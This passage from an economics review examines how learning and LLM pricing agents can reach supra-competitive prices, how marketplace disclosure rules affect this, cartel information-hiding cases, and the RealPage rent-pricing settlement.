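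As in the first-price auctions, the agents that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged relied on out-of-date estimates. Their initial estimates were too high for every price, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they switched to another. They stopped switching when both happened to charge the same price and half the market earned them more than their estimates for any other price. In one simulation this happened at a price of 8.89. A seller that undercut slightly would have nearly doubled its profit, but its estimates for lower prices dated from periods when its rival charged even less.

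A longer paper, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes' *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2022), also tested agents that remembered both sellers' last prices and valued future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Agents | Median price, own-price updating | Median price, every-price updating |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, no memory, no concern for the future | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Two sellers with both | 10.00 | 6.25 |
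| Three sellers with both | 9.17 | 3.34 |

The table helps reconcile the two auction studies. Every-price updating lowers prices whether or not agents have memory, while memory and patience raise prices under both learning rules. Publishing rivals' prices lets agents remember those prices and use them to update every estimate, so the net effect depends on how agents use the data. If the operator hides prices, agents resemble those in the first row with own-price updating, where the price is 8.34. If it publishes prices, two sellers end up at 10 if they only remember them, and at 6.25 if they also use them to update every estimate. The comparison is rough because the agents in the first row also ignored the future.

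An owner could get some of the benefit without any data on rivals. Asker and colleagues gave memoryless agents one fact, that customers never buy more at a higher price. An agent that charges 5 and sells nothing can then infer that it would also have sold nothing at 6 or 7, and it lowers its estimates for those prices too. The agents needed to see only their own sales, and prices in these simulations ended between 2.03 and 3.84. Making agents experiment more often was less effective, and the median price was still 4.15 in the version with the most experimentation.

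However, owners may not want their agents to learn this way. Two sellers both earn high profits if they both use own-price updating, but if either switches to every-price updating, prices become competitive and both earn little. Asker and colleagues point out that a seller therefore never loses by choosing own-price updating, whatever its rival does. A marketplace can send feedback to every agent, but it cannot make the agents use it. But one seller using it can be enough to bring down the price, at least when agents have no memory.

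### Bidders that do not need the feedback

Many learning programs bid competitively without knowing the minimum bid to win. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids, but found that these bids depended on the agents' settings. In the original experiments, agents started with payoff estimates higher than any bid could earn. When Bichler and colleagues started all the estimates at zero and kept the rate of experimentation constant, the agents reached the competitive benchmark. Bids also rose towards it when the discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.99.

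Mixing different types of agent had a similar effect. Exp3, an alternative to Q-learning, gives each bid a probability and raises that probability when the bid does well. Two Exp3 agents quickly reached the competitive benchmark, and a Q-learning agent facing an Exp3 agent reached it more slowly. Most other pairings were competitive too, but a few that included a Q-learning agent still produced low bids.

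Large advertising platforms may not have many Q-learning bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that Banchio and Skrzypacz's result comes entirely from Q-learning, whereas the main bidding systems on these platforms spread a fixed budget over many auctions. These systems lower their bids when they are spending too fast and raise them when they are spending too slowly. Their bids could be low because their budgets are small, and telling them the minimum bid to win would not change that.

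### Low bids from bidders that maximise return

Advertisers' goals can also cause low revenue in a first-price auction. Advertisers often hire a specialist firm to spend a set budget and judge the firm by its return on investment, which is profit divided by cost. Suppose an advertising slot is worth 0.80. Buying it for 0.40 gives a profit of 0.40 and a return of 100%. Buying it for 0.20 raises the profit by only half, to 0.60, but triples the return to 300%. A bidder that maximises return is therefore more willing to risk losing the auction to pay less than one that maximises profit.

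The 2026 version of Bichler and colleagues' study works out how much less such a bidder would offer. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reserve price is $r$. In the first-price equilibrium, a return-maximising bidder with value $v$ bids

$$\beta(v) = \frac{v}{1 + \ln(v/r)}.$$

In a first-price auction with a reserve price of 0.05, a return-maximising bidder with a value of 0.80 offers about 0.21, while a profit-maximising bidder would offer about 0.40. In a second-price auction, both would bid 0.80. The formulas imply that with two return-maximising bidders, the first-price auction brings in about 45% less revenue than the second-price one. The gap shrinks as more bidders take part.

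No bidder in this equilibrium relies on the others to hold back, so there is no collusion for a disclosure rule to disrupt. In simulations with three such bidders, several kinds of learning agent came close to the predicted bids while seeing only their own results. An operator whose revenue falls after a switch to first-price auctions should therefore find out what its bidders are maximising before blaming collusion. Bichler and colleagues stress that their results do not rule out collusion in real advertising markets, where budgets, bidders and the value of slots keep changing.

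### LLM agents that see the minimum bid

An LLM agent can consider alternative bids without updating a table. If it knows the auction's rules and that its bid of 0.40 beat one of 0.30, it can reason that 0.35 would have been enough. The minimum bid to win helps with this calculation, but an agent that reads a record of past auctions can also use that figure to monitor its rival.

Fish and colleagues tested LLM agents in nearly the same auction as Banchio and Skrzypacz. Two bidders with the same value bid in repeated first-price auctions, with ties broken at random. The shared value was 1, 3.2 or 10, each in a third of the runs, and the competitive benchmark was for both to bid the full value. After every auction, each agent learned whether it had won and the minimum bid needed to win. The same feedback had made Q-learning bidders compete, and with only two bidders it also revealed the rival's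 exact bid.

Because the agents always received this feedback, the design cannot separate the feedback's effect on learning from its effect on monitoring. Separating the two would require a second group of agents that learned only whether they had won, and preferably a third group with several rivals, where the minimum bid reveals less.

GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in Shah and colleagues' one-off auctions, which suggests that newer LLM agents have little to learn from the feedback. It may matter more as a way for bidders to monitor each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of LLM sellers charged higher prices when each could see the other's past prices than when only one could. But bidders may behave differently from sellers in a pricing game.

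### Choosing what to send

The case for revealing the minimum bid to win is strongest in a first-price auction with simple learning agents that have no memory of their rivals' bids. The operator should send each bidder its own figure privately and leave out names and all other bids. This reveals little about any one bidder when there are many, but when there are only two, it tells each the other's bid, and the case for disclosure is weaker if either agent keeps a history.

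In search auctions like those of Decarolis and colleagues, where agents remember past bids and each winner pays the next-highest bid, the operator should hide rivals' bids. In the experiments, disclosure reduced revenue and showed no offsetting benefit. For LLM agents, withholding the minimum bid is the safer default until someone tests these agents with and without that information.

An operator could help agents learn by sending them a summary instead of a record of each auction. In the freight marketplace, each carrier might receive a weekly table showing how often different offers would have won loads on a route. The last column is for a carrier with costs of $800.

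| Offer | Share of last week's loads it would have won | Average profit per load |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 30% | $60 |
| $950 | 55% | $82.50 |
| $900 | 80% | $80 |

The carrier's agent can update its estimates for all three offers and choose $950 without knowing who won any particular load or at what price. None of these experiments tested such a table. The table would still reveal a long-lasting price cut, and with only two carriers it would nearly reveal the rival's offers. It would be most useful on routes with many carriers.

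Operators usually cannot see which software their bidders use, or whether it has a memory. They can still test a feedback rule by introducing it on randomly chosen routes and comparing winning offers on those routes with winning offers on the others. Randomising by route is better than randomising by load, because an agent that learns from the feedback on one load will use it when bidding for the next. The test would have to run long enough to detect agents that first use the feedback to compete and later learn to use it to collude.

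## High prices among agents that cannot see their rivals

If an operator hides every bid and price, each agent sees only its own sales and profits. It can't watch for rivals' price cuts, and it may not know that it has rivals. Simulated sellers in this position have still ended up close to the monopoly price. This is not tacit collusion in the strict sense, because the sellers can't monitor each other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also treats collusion as a narrower category than anti-competitive pricing by algorithms. Buyers pay too much whether or not the pricing counts as collusion, and restricting data on rivals does not help them.

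### Price tests that coincide

Suppose a shop raises its price by 10 cents and loses few customers because a competitor happened to raise its price at the same time, leaving them nowhere cheaper to go. If the shop can't see the competitor's price, it may wrongly conclude that its customers don't mind paying more. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) showed that pricing agents can make this mistake repeatedly.

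In their main simulations, two sellers have no costs, and each sells

$$q = 0.48 - 0.9p + 0.6r,$$

where $p$ is its own price and $r$ is its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues work out what a seller would learn if it estimated demand from its own prices alone. When the two prices move independently, an increase of 0.10 costs the seller 0.09 in sales. It estimates its customers' response correctly, and both sellers end up at 0.40. When the two prices always move together, the same increase costs only 0.03, because the rival's increase brings back 0.06. The seller then believes that its sales are $0.48 - 0.3p$, and the best price on that belief is 0.80.

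The agents' prices moved together because of how they chose which price to try. They used an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for testing options whose payoffs are unknown. In its basic form, it gives each price the score

$$\bar{\pi} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit at that price so far, $t$ is the current period and $n$ is the number of times the agent has charged the price. The second term is a bonus for prices that the agent has rarely tried. In every period, the agent charges the price with the highest score, so it makes no random choices except to break ties.

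With only two prices and perfectly steady demand, two such agents charge the same price as each other from the third period on. Each tries both prices once in the first two periods. If they try them in the same order, their records are identical. If they try them in opposite orders, each has charged the low price against a high one and the high price against a low one, so their records are still identical. Identical records lead to identical choices, so the agents only ever compare the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low one, and the high price is more profitable. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of periods in which either agent charges the low price falls towards zero.

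Random changes in demand give the agents different records, which can lead them to behave differently. The main simulations used a refined version of the algorithm with 91 possible prices from 0.10 to 1.00. There were 500 runs at each level of noise, each lasting 2 million periods.

| Largest random error in a period's profit | Median price | Runs where the two prices were within a cent |
|---|---|---|
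| 10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

Agents that sometimes chose prices at random competed even without noisy demand. When each agent picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit, the median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, found a similar pattern for a wider class of learning methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of identical agents that never chose at random always ended up cooperating. Agents that kept making some random choices never cooperated in the long run, and agents that gradually stopped making them sometimes did. Breaking ties at random may not be enough to prevent cooperation.

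To keep prices competitive, sellers also have to continue their random price tests. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) models sellers that set prices at random at first, then estimate demand while ignoring competitors and charge what looks like the best price. Even when the initial tests are independent, the sellers' later prices become correlated and rise above the competitive level.

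Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of this on Amazon, using the prices of the top two sellers for each of 830 products. The correlations between the two prices clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. Among the quarter of products with the steadiest demand, judged by the number of new reviews, the top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. Deliberate price matching is an unlikely explanation, because the median correlation was 0.54 where neither seller appeared to use software that tracked competitors, compared with 0.14 where both did. But the researchers could not see sellers' costs, and a higher wholesale price would also raise both prices at once. They do not claim that coinciding tests caused the pattern.

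### Estimates that go out of date together

The outdated estimates that kept first-price bids low can also keep Q-learning agents' prices high, even if the agents never stop trying prices at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives an example of two sellers that have no costs and can each charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal, and they buy more when the lower price is 0.5. Each seller's profit is as follows.

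| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging 0.5 is better whatever the rival does. But an agent that updates its estimate only for the price it just charged may not learn this. Suppose both agents have been charging 2 for a while and estimate the value of charging 2 at about 1.

1. One agent occasionally tests 0.5 and earns 1.25. After enough tests, its estimate for 0.5 rises above 1 and it switches to that price.
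2. The other agent now earns nothing at 2. Its estimate for 2 falls until 0.5 looks better, and it switches too.
3. Both now earn 0.625. They charge 0.5 in almost every period, so their estimates for it fall quickly.
4. They rarely test 2, so their estimates for it still mostly reflect the time when both charged it. Before long 2 looks better again, and both go back to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. An agent that tried charging 2 during the third step would earn nothing and lower its estimate, but such tests are too rare to break the cycle. I applied their equations to this example, assuming that the agents ignore future profits and start with identical estimates. The equations imply that the agents can keep cycling unless they choose at random at least 27% of the time. If they choose at random 10% of the time, they can end up charging 2 in about 95% of periods.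 In one of the paper's own examples, the threshold is about 70%. Studies of Q-learning usually set the rate of random choice at 10% or less.

The agents in Hansen and colleagues' study needed only 1%, probably because they averaged all their past results. In a plain average, the tenth result at a given price moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that result, and the thousandth moves it a thousandth of the way. Each test of a rarely used price therefore has a larger effect, which makes up for the small number of tests. A Q-learning agent corrects every estimate by the same fraction, however rarely it has used that price.

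As with the first-price bidders, the cycle disappears if agents update their estimates for all prices equally fast, which usually requires knowing what rivals charged.

### Agents built on the same model

LLM agents might also charge similar prices because they share a model, much as most of Anthropic's agents separately chose the same branch name. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing this idea with prices. Lee put four sellers in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. In this four-seller market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a small DeepSeek model, all at their lowest reasoning settings. They could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention competitors' strategies.

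Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers obtained over the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Share of the possible gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
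| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Before every decision, each of these agents saw a table of all four sellers' prices over the last 20 periods, along with its own sales and profits. The high prices could therefore come from watching one another, from shared habits, or from both. Only the agents' first prices, which they chose before they had any data, show the effect of a shared model by itself.

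On that first move, agents with the same model sometimes all chose the same price. All 220 Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude agents at 2.50. The DeepSeek and GPT agents opened at 2.74 and 1.87 on average, but their prices varied widely. Two sellers that both use Gemini would thus start at the same high price without any information about each other. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and each earned less than half of its competitive profit, because that price is so far above the monopoly price.

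Mixing models had no consistent effect. Mixed markets obtained 31% of the possible gain on average and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to have higher profits than the single-model results would suggest, and those with Claude but not Gemini tended to have lower ones. None of the differences for two-model markets is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Mixing increased competition most clearly in the market with one seller of each kind.

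Lee attributes Gemini's effect to its opening price and the price at which it stops cutting. Gemini opened highest, lowered its price over about 30 periods and then mostly held it. Its rivals often settled at slightly lower prices and earned more. In markets with both, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and Gemini sellers 1.85. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%.

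Since the agents rarely punished price cuts, hiding rivals' prices might not have made much difference once the market had settled. It might even have kept prices higher, because in the early periods Gemini and DeepSeek agents quickly cut their prices when a rival was cheaper. To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat the study with agents that see only their own sales. GPT agents would be hard to test this way, because their prices drifted without settling and were usually far above the monopoly level when all four sellers used GPT.

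A shared model could also link sellers through its training. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* models two sellers that take advice from the same LLM, whose provider retrains it on the results. An LLM that starts out favouring high prices can keep recommending them if its advice reflects its internal preference closely enough and the sellers follow it. The market moves towards competition when sellers use different providers, follow the advice less closely, or receive advice with added randomness.

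### Telling the causes apart

An operator that still publishes prices can first test whether agents rely on them by hiding the prices of randomly chosen products. If those products stay just as expensive for long enough, the agents are probably not relying on the published prices. The operator can then look for other patterns, though none is conclusive.

| Possible cause | Opening prices | Later prices | Further evidence |
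|---|---|---|---|
| Coinciding price tests | No particular pattern | Sellers try the same prices in the same periods, and low prices become rarer | Prices are higher and closer together where demand is steadier |
| Outdated estimates | No particular pattern | Sellers repeatedly drop to low prices and return to high ones | Prices fall when agents can update every estimate |
| Shared model | The same before anyone has made a sale | Vary by model | Sellers with that model open at the same price in unrelated markets |

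Price cycles are especially hard to interpret. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that spontaneous coupling looks the same to an outside observer as collusion under imperfect monitoring, which has occasional price wars. Demand data may help distinguish the two, because price wars like those in Green and Porter's model should tend to follow weak demand, while coupled agents can start a new cycle when demand has not changed.

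Two sellers could also open at the same price because a supplier recommends it or because their costs are similar. A change in sellers' opening prices on the day their AI provider released a new version would be stronger evidence. To check for this, the operator would need to know which model each seller uses. It could ask at registration without telling other sellers.

### Noise and separate experiments

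Adding noise to agents' results looks impractical. In Hansen and colleagues' formulas, a seller earns about 0.19 per period when both charge the monopoly price. Random errors of up to 1, about five times that profit, still left the median price at 0.64. Errors had to reach 2.5 to bring it down to 0.48. When the errors started at that size but shrank over time, the price was 0.74. Noise also makes it harder to price well when there is no competitor. With the largest errors, a single owner of both products charged only 0.66 instead of 0.80. An operator also can't easily hide a seller's own sales from that seller.

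Varying sellers' prices independently is more promising. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize* cites related work in which sellers also ignored their competitors but kept making small, independent price changes, and ended up at the competitive price. An operator could create similar variation by funding small random discounts, chosen separately for each seller, and telling each seller how its sales responded. The seller would learn how customers react when only its own price changes. This would work only if the seller used the data to set its prices, and nobody seems to have tried it with AI agents.

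Random update times are easier to introduce, and in simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues they brought memoryless Q-learning agents close to the competitive benchmark. Hansen and colleagues left the effect on UCB agents to future research. Neither measure would change the opening price an LLM agent sets before it has any data.

### Whether better algorithms would solve the problem

Some researchers think these high prices result from bad learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, call them "spurious" collusion when they appear in markets where real collusion is impossible. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that bought and sold stored electricity and saw only past market prices and their own payoffs. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute these outcomes to incomplete exploration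 rather than sophistication, and suggest that a regulator could correct them by intervening while the agents are learning.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, extended this argument with a theoretical model in which two Q-learning agents with no memory may wrongly estimate that cooperating is more profitable than competing. The agents never correct this error if they reduce their exploration too quickly, but they do not settle on cooperation if they keep exploring at a constant rate indefinitely. This is consistent with Banchio and Mantegazza's result, in which coupled agents never settle either. Buyers benefit little, however, if the agents cycle between prices and spend most of their time at the high one.

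Abada and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents remembered the last market price. Q-learning agents cooperated less when they explored more, across final exploration rates from 0.1% to 10%. Three other learning methods, including a more sophisticated neural-network method, did not produce the apparent collusion. The neural-network agents also consistently earned more than the Q-learning agents they played against, so an owner acting alone would have reason to switch to them. Asker and colleagues, by contrast, found that a seller never lost by keeping the simpler learning rule.

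But the algorithms that lead to high prices are not always bad ones. For a seller with no competitors, UCB is guaranteed to find the best price eventually, and no other method does better in the long run. Douglas and colleagues point out that the agents that reliably compete in their model never stop choosing at random, so they keep wasting periods on bad choices and are worse for their owners. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) agrees that some earlier results depended on restricted exploration or identical algorithms, but shows that prices can be high even when sellers make no threats and try to maximise their own revenue.

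The prices UCB sellers reach can depend more on the other sellers' software than on how good the algorithm is. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, two UCB sellers that learned only from their own profits were still near the highest allowed price after 10 million periods. When a UCB seller was paired in turn with six other learning programs, five of the six pairs ended up near the competitive price.

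GPT-5-mini's high prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggest that more capable LLMs do not necessarily compete harder either. Lee tested only cheap models with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, agents might work out that 3.00 is too high and agree on a more profitable price.

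## When secrecy or selective disclosure helps the colluders

A cartel may be more stable if its members know less about one another, because information about rivals helps a potential cheat decide when and where to undercut them. Most arguments for hiding prices focus on the opposite effect, that colluders who cannot see one another's prices struggle to catch a cheat.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, give the example of two sellers who each take a cart to a park, loaded with either ice cream or umbrellas. Ice cream sells on sunny days and umbrellas on rainy ones. If neither seller knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each has the market to itself some of the time. If they hear a forecast first, both bring whatever will sell that day and compete.

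### Dividing a market by territory

Cartel members often agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Suppose that in the freight marketplace, one carrier serves the north and another the south. Each region has ten loads a week. Shippers will pay up to $1,000 per load in a slack week and $1,400 in a busy one. Slack and busy weeks are equally likely, and demand is independent across regions. Hauling a load costs the local carrier $600 and the outsider $800.

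If the carriers collude, each charges the most that shippers in its own region will pay and earns $6,000 a week on average. If they compete, the local carrier can charge only $800 and earns $2,000. Cheating therefore costs a carrier $4,000 a week once the other responds.

A carrier that does not know demand in the other region does best to quote slightly under $1,400 there. It gains $6,000 if the week is busy and nothing if it is slack, or $3,000 on average. If the marketplace publishes demand for each region, the carrier can wait for a busy week and gain the full $6,000. Collusion holds when the gain is no more than $4,000 × $\delta/(1-\delta)$.

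| What a carrier knows about the other region | Largest expected gain from cheating | Discount factor needed for collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,000 | 0.43 |
| This week's demand | $6,000 | 0.60 |

Last week's prices would be almost as useful to a cheat if busy spells lasted several weeks. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that when a cartel divides the market this way, better information about rivals' prices and sales can raise but never lower the discount factor it needs to sustain collusion.

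Their result depends on several conditions. A member must always notice when an outsider enters its home market, even if the outsider wins no business. If the carriers in the example noticed only lost loads, a cheat could quote just under $1,400 every week and get caught only in the weeks when it won. The threshold would then be 0.60 even without demand data. Members must also be able to set the right price at home without knowing about conditions elsewhere. The other conditions are more technical. One is that members either know one another's costs, which lets them punish a cheat as harshly as possible, or cannot learn them at all.

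When one of the first two conditions fails, the cartel may do best with a moderate amount of information. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, more precise data make it easier both to detect an intruder and to time an intrusion, and collusion is easiest at an intermediate level of precision. In another example, better demand forecasts also help members set their own prices, and more patient cartels benefit from more precise forecasts.

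The effect may be small in a busy marketplace. Carriers that meet every week and expect to keep doing so would have discount factors well above 0.60, so publishing demand would not stop them from colluding. As with delayed prices, the effect matters more when a contract is unusually large or a carrier may soon leave.

### Cartels that hid data from their own members

Several European cartels kept members from seeing one another's sales. At meetings of the Italian branch of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales. Everyone saw the total, so each firm could work out its own market share but not the others'. Members of a plasterboard cartel sent their figures to a consultant, who returned only the total.

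A cartel of copper plumbing tube makers, which ran from 1988 to 2001, had more detailed data at first. Members reported their sales in each country to one person, who entered them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998, they reported instead to a statistical bureau that gave them only totals. The cartel protected its main producers' home markets and gave each country a "market leader" to set the local price.

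These cartels were plainly illegal, so they probably weren't hiding the data to comply with antitrust law. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider it plausible that hiding the data from rivals made firms more willing to report their sales, but point out that some cartels, including the plasterboard one, could check members' figures with audits.

The copper case does not fit the theory perfectly. Foreign tubes were easy to spot because each country required its own certification label, but the evidence for this goes only up to 1995, before the cartel switched to sharing only totals. The lysine cartel is a counterexample, because it protected home markets but shared each firm's sales with its members. In the sample that Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss, three of the four cartels that hid individual data protected home markets, compared with 10 of the 20 others. That difference is too small to be statistically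 significant.

### An intermediary that knows demand

The consultant in the plasterboard case only added up sales. A pricing service can also tell its clients what to charge, using information it does not share with them. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees demand, which the sellers cannot see, and decides what to reveal to maximise their collusive profit. The sellers see each other's prices and can detect any price cut, but they do not know how much a cut would gain them today.

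Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, model a market in which two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Customers buy $\theta - p$ units at the lower price $p$, all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. In every period, demand $\theta$ is equally likely to be high ($\theta_H = 10$) or low ($\theta_L = 6$).

When demand is high, the monopoly price is 5 and the sellers earn 25 between them. When it is low, the price is 3 and they earn 9. Sellers who always know demand therefore earn 8.5 each on average if they collude fully. The best time to cheat is when demand is high, because undercutting then brings in 25 instead of 12.5. If cheating starts a permanent price war with no profits, full collusion holds when

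$$12.5 \le 8.5\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or in general when}\quad \delta \ge \frac{2\theta_H^2}{3\theta_H^2+\theta_L^2}.$$

With these demand levels, the threshold discount factor is 200/336, or about 0.595. Sellers who never learn the level of demand charge 4 in every period and need a discount factor of only 0.5, because they expect the same gain from undercutting in every period.

When the discount factor is below the threshold of 0.595, sellers who know demand have to lower their price in booms until undercutting is no longer profitable, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. The intermediary can avoid this by sometimes reporting high demand when demand is low. Sellers who receive a "high" report then know that demand may be low, so they expect to gain less from undercutting. The table uses Wang and Ye's formulas with a discount factor of 0.55. Buyers' gain is the most they would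 have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

| What the intermediary reveals | Price when demand is low | Price when demand is high | Sellers' average joint profit | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Everything | 3.00 | 1.70 | 11.6 | 19.5 |
| High demand always, low demand 66% of the time | 3.00, or 4.49 after a false report | 4.49 | 16.5 | 9.3 |

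When demand can take many values, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the best policy for the sellers is upper censorship, in which the intermediary reveals the exact level of demand if it is below a cutoff and otherwise reveals only that demand is high. Prices then vary with demand below the cutoff but stay fixed above it. Buyers never pay less than they would under full disclosure, and they often pay more.

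Demand data can therefore help or hinder colluders. It helps sellers who see only a noisy market price, because they can tell a rival's price cut from a slump in demand. If sellers already see each other's prices, they learn from the data when undercutting would be most profitable, which makes collusion harder only if they are fairly impatient. Above a discount factor of 0.595, these sellers earn most when they know demand exactly, so the intermediary has no reason to hide it.

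The best disclosure policy for sellers also depends on the market. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that full disclosure is best for them when products differ and demand is linear. They report that Harrington and Ortner found the same for a market where changes in individual firms' demand cancel out. If the intermediary knows the sellers' common cost instead of demand, more accurate information can benefit buyers.

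A Japanese bidding ring, the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative, hid cost information in a similar way. Before the largest project it bid on, its director collected the detailed plans the town had given to invited bidders. Without the plans, members would find it harder to estimate the cost and tell whether a lower bid would be profitable. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the ring did this only for that project, where cheating was most tempting.

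### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it, alleging that it combined competing landlords' private data to reduce competition among them. According to the complaint, RealPage told clients that a "rising tide raises all ships". Landlords could accept its recommendations in bulk but had to reject them one at a time.

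Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that RealPage fits most of their model fairly well. It has more than 80% of the market for this kind of software and knows more about demand than its clients do. It also withholds details about individual competitors even when clients ask for them, though it cited the risk of a collusion case as its reason.

Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used the software charged much lower rents than others during the financial crisis and slightly higher rents in other years. This is consistent with an intermediary that gives precise news in slumps and vague news in booms. But software could also cut rents sharply in a crisis by reacting to demand faster than a human manager. Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated that users' rents were better explained by a model in which landlords maximise their joint profit than by one in which each maximises its own, which is more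 direct evidence of coordination.

The model leaves out landlords that don't use the software. RealPage's clients account for about 10% of US rental homes, but most apartment buildings use algorithmic pricing in 18% of local market segments.

### Q-learning agents with demand reports

Wang and Ye tested the theory with pairs of Q-learning agents in the market described above. The agents could charge prices from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Before choosing a price, each saw both agents' prices from the previous period and, depending on the disclosure rule, a report on demand for that period and the one before.

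The researchers compared no disclosure, full disclosure and upper censorship, using discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Under upper censorship, they also varied the probability that the intermediary reported low demand truthfully, from 10% to 90%. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination.

In theory, sellers with discount factors from 0.50 to about 0.59 earn more without demand reports, and more patient sellers earn more with full disclosure. But among the agents, impatient ones earned more with full disclosure and patient ones earned more with none.

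Upper censorship with the best reporting probability beat full disclosure at every discount factor, as predicted. In theory, the best probability of reporting low demand truthfully should keep rising as the agents become more patient, but it rose only at low discount factors and then fell. An intermediary that chose a poor reporting rule could leave the agents worse off than full disclosure would.

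Wang and Ye ran two robustness checks. They first replaced upper censorship with reports that were equally likely to be wrong in booms and slumps, and the agents earned less at every discount factor. They then switched to Calvano and colleagues' type of demand, in which the sellers' products differ. Patient agents still earned more with no disclosure than with full disclosure, and impatient ones still earned less.

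The researchers do not explain why the agents do the opposite of what was predicted. Demand reports may give them too much to learn. Without reports, an agent has to distinguish 121 situations, one for each pair of previous prices. With reports, it has to distinguish 484, because the previous and current reports can each be high or low. Calzolari and colleagues gave a similar explanation for agents that colluded slightly more when they saw only a market price. If this is the cause, agents that learn more efficiently may not show the same reversal. An LLM agent told that demand is high this week might immediately see that undercutting would be unusually profitable, but these experiments did not test that.

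### Legal limits on shared data

In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends rents. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

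RealPage paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing, as Newsday reported. In a July 2026 filing, the Justice Department (2026) describes the judgment as entered. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states argues that the federal deal does not end their claims. Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 landlords, and a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

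The RealPage settlement is much stricter than earlier US guidance. Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information* describes a "safe harbor" that the US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023. It covered exchanges of data that were aggregated, anonymized by a third party and sufficiently old, and firms in many industries treated three months as old enough. Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* reports that the settlement bars the product from using even aggregated or anonymous data from other landlords, with narrow exceptions.

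The 12-month limit reflects the usual length of a lease, as Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains, so copying it into a market where prices change daily would make little sense. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no fixed age at which data become harmless, because that age depends on the market. They treat aggregated figures as less risky if individual firms are hard to identify from them.

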